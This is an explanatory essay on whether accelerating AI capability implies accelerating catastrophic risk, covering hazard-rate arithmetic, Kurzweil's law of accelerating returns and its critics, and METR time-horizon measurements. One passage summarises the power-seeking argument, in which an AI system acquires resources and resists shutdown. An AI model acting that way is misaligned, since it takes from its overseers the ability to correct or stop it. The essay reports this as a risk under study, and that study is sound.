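# Does accelerating AI capability imply accelerating catastrophic risk?

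## What exactly is the argument?

Researchers, company leaders and philosophers disagree about how much danger the recent rapid improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) brings. One common argument is that the abilities of AI systems are growing exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage each year, and that more able systems can do more damage. Catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worldwide collapse, must therefore be growing exponentially too. The claim about exponential growth is older than today's AI. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has argued for decades that technology as a whole improves exponentially and is heading for a singularity, a period of change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history.

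Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes something close to the inference in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He cites scaling laws, which link an AI model's performance to the computing power behind it, as evidence that cognitive ability is rising exponentially, and he expects both risks and opportunities to "compound surprisingly quickly from here". David Dalrymple, an AI safety expert who works with Britain's advanced research agency, also links rapid capability growth to risk in The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years*. He says that some AI skills double every eight months and that the science needed to guarantee safe behaviour may not arrive in time.

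Neither man claims that risk doubles whenever capability does. A listener can easily assume this, but the assumption needs a good deal of justification.

### The four steps

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. AI capability, meaning what AI systems can do as measured by some test, has grown exponentially.
2. It will go on growing exponentially.
3. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet, rises in step with capability.
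4. Nothing offsets that rise.

Therefore the hazard rate will grow exponentially, and as fast as capability.

The conclusion needs all four of these claims, and any one can be false while the other three are true. The record of past growth is disputed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the best-known data do not support an exponential curve. Even if the record is sound, growth could later slow, and the forecast would then be wrong.

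AI can become more capable without becoming more hazardous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might fail disastrously, points out that a better model does not automatically gain wider permissions, greater reliability or more influence on the world, since someone has to connect it to other systems.

That leaves the offset. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separate it cleanly from the direct effect of technology by writing the hazard rate as a product:

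hazard rate = c × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here c is a constant, A is the level of technology, and x is a number between 0 and 1 that society can lower by giving up some consumption for safety. The exponents α and β set how strongly the hazard responds to A and x, respectively. If α is positive, technology raises the hazard when society doesn't react, but the hazard rises in proportion to technology only if α equals 1. Step 4 amounts to the claim that x never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that technology may always raise the hazard directly, but they find conditions under which the hazard first rises and then declines because a richer society buys more safety. Their model covers technology in general and assumes a planner who responds sensibly, so it shows that safety efforts could offset the added hazard, but not that they will for AI.

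*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint in AI development. In its calibration, one year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. If the hazard grew as fast as one of Dalrymple's skills that double every eight months, it would grow about 2.8-fold in a year. A year of safety research would then cancel that growth almost exactly, since 2.8 times 0.36 is about 1. The match is a coincidence, and the 0.36 comes from a calibration, not an experiment. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. But the calculation shows why it isn't enough to know that safety research exists or that capability is growing fast. We need to know both how fast the hazard grows with capability and how fast safety research reduces it.

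Read together, Amodei's later essays treat step 4 as true now but not inevitable, since he asserts that protection is lagging and denies that it has to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to slow the growth of capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* paraphrases him as writing that safety work is falling behind and the gap is widening. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that AI development is a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He holds that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

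Even as a description, the argument needs evidence. If capability improves faster than control, the gap between them widens, but this follows from arithmetic alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* contains the same formula, with a warning that it is not evidence that capability is in fact outrunning control. Showing that would require measuring both on a common scale, and showing that the gap leads to catastrophe would also require an explanation of what goes wrong.

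Some evidence suggests that people disagree mainly about the causal steps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a set of language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions on AI voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic, yet the opposing speakers disagreed over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over current facts. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about step 4. LeCun denied it, arguing that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy answered, in effect, that permanent safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

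Across the interviews, speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts but left about a third of their causal premises unstated. Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of expert opinion. But if the pattern holds more widely, people are more likely to assume steps 3 and 4 without defending them than they are to assume step 2 that way.

### What "exponential" and "accelerating" mean

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the shape of a curve, and four shapes come up again and again.

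| Growth | Values in successive years | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | Add 10 each year |
| Exponential | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 | Double each year |
| Hyperbolic | 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, then no finite value | Divide 60 by the number of years left before year six |
| Logistic | 3, 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89, 94 | Nearly double at first, then level off below a ceiling of 100 |

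Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. In the table, the doubling time is one year, whether the quantity grows from 10 to 20 or from 160 to 320. For small growth rates, the doubling time in years is approximately 70 divided by the yearly percentage, which gives ten years at 7% and seventy at 1%. Exponential growth can therefore be slow and no cause for alarm, as in a savings account at 1% interest.

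The doubling time of hyperbolic growth keeps shrinking. The series in the table takes three years to go from 10 to 20, a year and a half from 20 to 40, and nine months from 40 to 80. At year six, the formula requires dividing by zero. Exponential growth, by contrast, has a finite value at every date.

The logistic curve is difficult for forecasters because its first few values look like the start of an exponential. Its yearly gains grow until it reaches its inflection point at 50, half its ceiling, and then shrink. Someone who saw only 3, 6, 11 and 20 would have trouble telling the two shapes apart.

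A report that AI progress is accelerating is compatible with three of the four shapes, including the logistic one, which is about to flatten. The exponential series accelerates in absolute terms, adding 10, then 20, then 40, then 80, but its percentage growth rate stays at 100% a year. The hyperbolic series accelerates in both senses, with yearly growth of 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The logistic series accelerates in absolute terms up to its inflection point, even though its percentage growth rate falls from the start. The three can be told apart by whether the doubling time is constant, shrinking or getting longer.

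The answer also depends on the test's scale. A quantity that doubles every year is accelerating, but a test that records its logarithm will show a straight line for the same progress. So step 1 has no definite meaning until someone names the test, and neither does "in step" in step 3.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

"The risk" can mean two quantities. The hazard rate is the probability per year of a catastrophe at a given time, provided one has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens at some point during a longer period, such as the next fifty years.

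To get from one to the other, add up the hazard over the whole period. That sum is the total hazard, and

probability of survival = e^(−total hazard)

where e is about 2.718. Cumulative risk is 1 minus the probability of survival. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the sum itself "cumulative risk". It is not a probability, however, so a separate name is safer.)

A hazard rate of 1% a year for 50 years gives a total hazard of 0.5, so the probability of survival is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and the cumulative risk is about 39%. The risk is less than 50% because each year's 1% applies only if the earlier years passed without a catastrophe. Gan does the same calculation for 1% a month over a year, which gives a total hazard of 0.12 and a cumulative risk of about 11%.

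A probability cannot exceed 1, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, but the total hazard has no upper limit. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, humanity has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during an eighteen-month sprint from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Both Gan and *Agreements Have a Clock* convert that judgment into a total hazard of about 1.39. Doubling the total hazard raises the cumulative risk from 75% to 94%.

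The hazard rate can also keep doubling, and an example with made-up numbers shows what the full four-step argument would imply. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year after that. Cumulative risk is then about 3% after five years, 40% after nine, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. It roughly doubles each year at first, then grows more slowly as it approaches 100%. If the hazard rate had stayed at 0.1%, cumulative risk after twelve years would have been 1.2%. (By the twelfth year the hazard rate is about 2 per year. It can exceed 1 because it is a rate rather than a probability, and at that rate there is still a 14% chance of getting through a full year without a catastrophe.) Because the result depends so heavily on whether the doubling continues, a small error in any of the four steps can change it greatly.

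The argument also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, defines catastrophic risk to include globally devastating harm as well as threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Existential catastrophe is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or what Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but probably not existential. People could recover from it and later face another, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once. Evidence that AI makes such a pandemic more likely is therefore not necessarily evidence about extinction.

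The survival formula also fits some accounts of existential catastrophe better than others. It suits the philosopher Toby Ord's view of existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an alternative in which smaller harms, none of them existential on its own, accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. The hazard rate could still be defined as the chance per year of crossing that threshold, but it would depend on the damage already done as well as on how capable the systems are that year. It could therefore rise even if capability stayed the same.

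### High, rising, or rising as fast as capability

Three different conclusions often appear together in this debate: that the risk is high, that it is rising, and that it is rising as fast as capability. Only the third requires the whole argument.

Most of the headline numbers are claims that the risk is high. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026). In the same report, Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, put the chance of losing control of AI within a few decades at "way above 50%" if an unrestrained race continues. These estimates cover different events over different periods, so they can't be compared directly. Neither shows whether the risk is rising or falling over time. A 10% risk over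 ten years could come from a flat hazard rate of about 1% a year, or from one that starts at 0.01%, doubles every year and ends above 5%, so we can't tell from Hubinger's estimate alone which he has in mind.

A belief in high risk also doesn't have to come from growth curves. One of the standard arguments that Bales and colleagues review, the problem of power-seeking, is based on the idea that many different goals give an AI system reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The remaining questions are whether such a system could succeed and why people would build it anyway. The argument concerns very capable systems, regardless of how quickly capability doubles along the way. Bales and colleagues report little consensus on how likely the outcome is, with some writers treating extinction as the default and others doubting that the risk deserves serious attention.

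The claim that risk is rising requires much less than the four steps. Greater capability only has to add some hazard, and safeguards have to remove less than it adds. This can be true even if capability grows linearly or the hazard responds weakly. Suppose capability doubles every year while the hazard rate rises by 10% a year. After ten years, capability has grown about a thousandfold and the hazard rate 2.6-fold. Assuming that the hazard rate grew as fast as capability would overstate its growth by a factor of nearly 400. But if the hazard rate began at 1% a year, it would have reached a worrying 2.6%.

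## How did Kurzweil get from past trends to a singularity, and what did he say about the danger?

In *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, Kurzweil (2005) explained that he started tracking technology because an inventor has to design for the world that will exist when the project ends, so he needed to predict what would be available by then. The charts he drew for that purpose grew into a general theory of progress, which Kurzweil (2001) set out at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

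Kurzweil argues against what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that the next few decades will bring change at today's pace. People easily assume this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that scanning the genome at the speed then possible would take thousands of years. Scanning got faster, and the project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

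### From cells to chips

The law starts from a feedback process in which evolution uses the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage goes faster. The first cells took billions of years. Once DNA could record successful designs, the major animal body plans appeared within tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* evolved in a few hundred thousand. Kurzweil treats technology as a faster continuation of this process, since people use each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, but they now design chips on computers that work out many of the details.

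As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on buying and improving it, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he calls "double exponential" growth.

Kurzweil accepts that every technology hits a limit. He calls a particular method of solving a problem a paradigm, and holds that each paradigm follows an S-curve, like the logistic growth described earlier. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is one of these S-curves in his account, and he expected it to end by 2019. As a paradigm matures, researchers and investors look for its replacement, and a new S-curve begins. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives vacuum tubes as an example. Engineers kept shrinking them through the 1950s until the tubes could no longer hold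 a vacuum, and by then transistors were already being sold in portable radios.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upwards, so growth was faster than exponential. He calculated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, so the trend began before chips and continued through four changes of technology.

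This is good evidence about computing. Kurzweil then makes a much broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives roughly this figure. The first decade is worth 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate grows continuously, the total is about 14,800. Either way, about half of the century's progress happens in its last ten years.

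The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has a way to measure "a year of progress" as they can measure computing per dollar. Kurzweil based the doubling every decade on his judgment of how long big changes took to develop and spread: tens of thousands of years for stone tools and the wheel, about a century for the printing press, and a few years for the World Wide Web.

### The equations

In a mathematical supplement to the essay, Kurzweil turns the feedback into a model of computing. It begins with two assumptions, here in slightly simplified notation:

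V = a × W

growth of W per year = b × V

V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and a and b are constants. By the first assumption, twice the knowledge gives twice the power. By the second, better computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their power. Together they make knowledge grow by a fixed percentage each year, so computing power grows exponentially:

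V = V₀ × e^(a × b × t)

Here V₀ is the starting value and t is the time in years.

The result depends heavily on the form of the first assumption. If power rises only with the square root of knowledge, perhaps because engineers find the easy improvements first, the same feedback makes V grow linearly. If power rises with the square of knowledge, growth is hyperbolic. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects, but he doesn't measure the relation between power and knowledge. The second assumption leaves no separate role for human researchers, because it makes new knowledge depend on computing power alone.

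This first model gives a constant doubling time, which doesn't match the bend in his chart. So Kurzweil adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too:

growth of W per year = b × N × V

With this change, the equations produce a true double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. (The final formula in the supplement has a slip, because by the usual rules of algebra its exponent grows only with the square of time. The equations leading up to it do give a double exponential.) But spending on computers can't outgrow the whole economy forever, so this assumption must eventually fail even if the others hold.

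For actual numbers, Kurzweil fits a curve to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Working out a few values shows how much acceleration the curve contains.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
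| 2050 | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

### The dates

Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that capacity in about 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains by about 2049.

Large errors in the brain estimate change these dates relatively little. Kurzweil calculates that if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he assumes, they would be delayed by about nine years, and if it were a billion times more complex, by about 24. The dates are much more sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If it had stayed at two years from 2000 onwards, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computation in about 2046.

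Kurzweil acknowledges that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. In 2001 he thought the most promising way to develop the software was to scan the brain and copy its methods. His two best-known dates assume that both the hardware and the software will arrive. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass for human in conversation, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

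He has kept to this timetable. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, places the singularity just before mid-century. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives the dates 2029 and 2045, and he repeated them in interviews when the book came out.

Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean change so fast that humans without technological enhancement can't follow it, so the date of 2045 depends on where one sets that threshold. The curve itself has no feature that marks the date. Kurzweil grants that growth stays finite at every date and that the singularity involves no mathematical break. He also writes of a "knee" where the curve shoots upwards, but the position of an exponential's knee depends on the scale of the chart.

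Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had argued for a singularity without relying on a law of history. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he wrote that creating greater-than-human intelligence would be enough to cause one, because such minds could create still greater ones. (The statistician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.) Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was gloomier than Kurzweil and counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

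### Does the law hold?

Kurzweil plots milestones such as the first cells and the printing press to show that acceleration runs through all of history. One axis of his chart shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks towards the present.

The chart could look like that even if change had never sped up, because people remember the recent past in more detail. If someone lists one milestone from a million years ago, one from 100,000, one from 10,000 and so on down to ten, each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event. The points then form a straight line whatever the events are. A writer in 1500 could have made the same chart and concluded that history was about to reach its climax.

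Kurzweil responded in the 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists of milestones from sources that included the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists show much the same trend. This addresses any bias peculiar to Kurzweil, but the lists' compilers could still share one, since all of them were looking back from the present.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied some of those lists, drew the opposite conclusion from such data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to thirteen sets of milestones and preferred the logistic. His logistic curve implies that the pace of change has already peaked and will now decline. It also implies that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, which suggests that milestone charts are weak evidence for either acceleration or slowdown.

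The historian Michael Bess attacks the extrapolation in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. He starts from the claim that all the progress of the twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the pace of 2000. He then supposes that progress doubles after fourteen years, again after seven, and so on. In about 27 years, a whole twentieth century of change fits into eight hours. But Bess's series is hyperbolic, and a rate that doubles every decade grows more slowly. At that rate, successive blocks of progress equal to the twentieth century's would take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. By 2100, a block would still take only about a week, which isn't much more plausible.

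Bess adds that exponential processes in the physical world always stop, as a nuclear chain reaction does when it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. Kurzweil agrees that matter and energy set a limit on computing, but in his models computing doesn't approach that limit in this century. He regards the other resources behind progress, namely better tools and human ingenuity, as practically unlimited.

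Some technologies have stopped improving long before reaching any such limit. Airliners fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s. Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, left service in 2003 without a successor, so the next S-curve never came. Flying has become much safer since the 1960s, so progress looks better by that measure, but safety hasn't improved nearly as fast as computing.

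Two of Kurzweil's own trends also failed to accelerate as he predicted. In 2001 he counted life expectancy among the exponential trends and predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Americans gained about two years of life expectancy over that decade. He also thought growth in output per worker was entering its explosive phase, but in most rich countries it slowed after about 2005.

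Kurzweil's 2001 essay applies the law to "all of technology", but in 2005 he defended it by saying that it can be seen most precisely in information technology, and added that "information technology is encompassing everything". The claim about information technology is reasonable, and it is the one that matters for AI. His addition is a forecast, and so far computers haven't made aeroplanes or medicine improve as fast as computers have.

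Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that the law worked even for AI. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that human-level AI would require a scientific understanding of the mind, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need increasingly specialised knowledge for each further advance.

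Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain contains a lot of repetition and that its basic design has to fit into the genome. He put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. But a genome builds a brain only with the help of a living cell, a body and years of experience, so its length doesn't tell us how hard the finished brain is to understand.

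Both sides were arguing about a route to AI that developers mostly didn't take. The leading systems of the 2020s came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without a theory of the mind or a scan of the brain. Their developers still understand them poorly. If the complexity brake is real, it may slow research on controlling such systems more than it slows their development.

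### Promise and peril

Kurzweil warns of dangers from exponential technology, but he has never inferred from it that disaster is coming. In the section "A Clear and Future Danger" of his 2001 essay, he warns that a routine college laboratory will soon have the means to make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also warns that nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, could endanger all life if the mechanism that limits their self-replication malfunctioned. A government or an extremist group could also use them to spy on people or control their thoughts. Kurzweil writes that progress will "literally get out of our control".

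Kurzweil remains an optimist partly because he expects people to merge with their machines. He thinks that if implants extend human brains and machine intelligence grows out of human civilisation, the future still belongs to us, and the singularity is a goal rather than "a grave danger to be avoided". He also believes that constructive uses of technology outweigh destructive ones today, and expects that to continue.

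*The Singularity Is Near* devotes a chapter to the "deeply intertwined promise and peril" of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which Kurzweil includes AI. He proposes specific defences against the dangers of the first two, such as faster development of antiviral drugs. But he sees no purely technical safeguard against a superior intelligence, since it could find a way round anything that a lesser one devised. He hopes that AI will absorb human values by developing gradually inside an open society.

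Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and was frightened by the conversation. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) accepts the trends. He had expected Moore's law to end around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. If it did, computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030, enough to make Kurzweil's predictions possible.

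Joy's fear comes from what the new technologies can do rather than from accelerating progress. An engineered organism or a nanobot can copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, but Joy expected that misusing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge. Small groups or even individuals could then cause destruction that had previously required a state. He also doubted that defences would help. A nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet might attack the planet itself, and he thought shields against genetics and robotics would be at least as dangerous as the threats.

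Bill Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research, which he called relinquishment. As precedent, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He admitted that a ban on the new technologies would be much harder to verify because companies were developing them for profit.

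In reply, Kurzweil distinguishes several levels of relinquishment. He argues that giving up all technology is neither possible nor desirable, and that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology is hardly better, because the field is the result of thousands of small steps in many industries. A broad ban would drive research underground, leave the expertise with the least responsible people, and deprive patients of cures that the same research could bring. He does support "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, or a design that lets a machine copy itself only after it receives instructions from a secure central server. He would leave the remaining risks to regulation and surveillance.

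Kurzweil's test case is the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they infected, but defences developed alongside them and have kept the damage far below the benefits of computing. He anticipates the objection that computer viruses don't usually kill anyone. He answers that this makes people more willing to release them and less determined to stop them, so society would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat.

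The comparison leaves out that programmers improved those defences over repeated outbreaks, which they could do because no single outbreak was fatal. An existential catastrophe would allow no second attempt. Bess makes a related complaint, that Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic. He cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, as evidence that history has no guaranteed direction.

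Technological pessimists have a poor record as well. In a response to Joy, Brown and Duguid recall that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true. The existence of a powerful technology didn't by itself determine what people would do with it.

Kurzweil and Joy were closer in their views than their reputations suggest. Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which means the chance of failure could be close to one half. In a joint New York Times article in October 2005, they criticised the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome and called for a major programme of defences against engineered viruses. Joy also endorsed *The Singularity Is Near*, though he noted that he differed from Kurzweil "on the balance of promise and peril".

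### What the law would mean for risk

If the law is true and the pace of progress doubles every decade, we can predict roughly how much new technology to expect and when, but not how dangerous it will be, because none of the variables in Kurzweil's equations represents harm or protection.

Deriving a risk from the law requires an assumption about how dangerous each unit of progress is. Purely as an illustration, each year's worth of progress at the 2001 rate could be assigned a 0.001% chance of catastrophe. The twentieth century contained about 20 such years by Kurzweil's 2004 count, which gives a cumulative risk of 0.02%. The twenty-first would contain 20,000, which gives a risk of about 18%, with half of the total hazard in the last decade. But if people managed to halve the danger in each unit of progress every ten years, the same technology would carry a constant hazard of 0.001% a year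 and a risk of about 0.1% for the whole century.

Kurzweil's law doesn't favour either of these futures. Vaccines and security software are technologies too, so the feedback that speeds up threats should also speed up many of the defences. It wouldn't necessarily speed up legislatures or treaty negotiations. If a safety law takes five years to pass, technology would advance in that time by about six years of progress at the 2001 rate if work on the law began in 2001, and by about 190 years if it began in 2051. Any protection that depends on slow institutions would therefore fall further behind each decade, unless people sped up those institutions or began the work much earlier.

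## Is AI capability growing exponentially?

Kurzweil's best data are about computing power, which is only one ingredient of AI. The first step of the argument is about what AI systems can do, which is harder to measure. The best-known attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) rated each model by the length of the tasks it could complete, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

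### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average in which one hour and four hours give two hours. In the original set, tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work.

METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, along with software that lets it use tools. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts the number of attempts in the original work at around eight per task, and METR now makes six. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. Slightly rearranged, the formula that Ge and colleagues give for it is:

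chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The last step compares models. METR takes the logarithm of each leading model's horizon and fits a straight line against release date:

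log h = a + b × release date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope b determines the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the time horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of slowing, but Ge and colleagues refitted the data and disagree.

METR (2026) explains that the horizon describes how much human work a task would take. People often mistake it for the time an AI system can work on its own, but AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks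 lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The record since GPT-4

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The intervals around them show how much each estimate might change with a different sample of tasks and attempts.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
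|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The intervals are wide, but even if GPT-4 belongs at the top of its interval and Opus 4.5 at the bottom, the horizon grew about 25-fold in under three years. The growth was also far from linear, since the horizon rose by a minute or two in the first fourteen months and by more than five hours in the next eighteen.

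The rate of growth is less certain, because it depends on the period and on the tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row for the new tasks uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. A single exponential would have the same doubling time in every row. The series fits better as a slow exponential followed by a faster one, and anyone extrapolating it has to choose between them. Changing the tasks also changed the trend. With the new set, the estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

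In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Opus 4.5's fell from 320 minutes to 293. At the pace since 2024, a 20% reduction is about a month's progress, so the trend still holds.

A more serious problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, a handful of failures determines where the curve crosses 50%, and small choices in the analysis can move that point a long way. METR (2026) described the set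 as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Mythos figure is a lower bound, so it can't show whether the trend sped up or slowed down that spring.

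Critics have also found thin data for shorter tasks. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks were in that range. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. These criticisms cast more doubt on the estimated length of the horizons than on the trend. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. However, an error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and METR has the fewest human times for the longest tasks.

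### The same models on a straight line

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it and GPT-5 about 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen roughly 15 points a year since about April 2024, which is linear growth.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the two charts are the same picture with a different vertical axis. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a test follows this formula:

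score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three by finding the values that best fit the known scores. When α is 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the test's difficulty, 27% if its capability is one unit lower, and 88% if it is two units higher.

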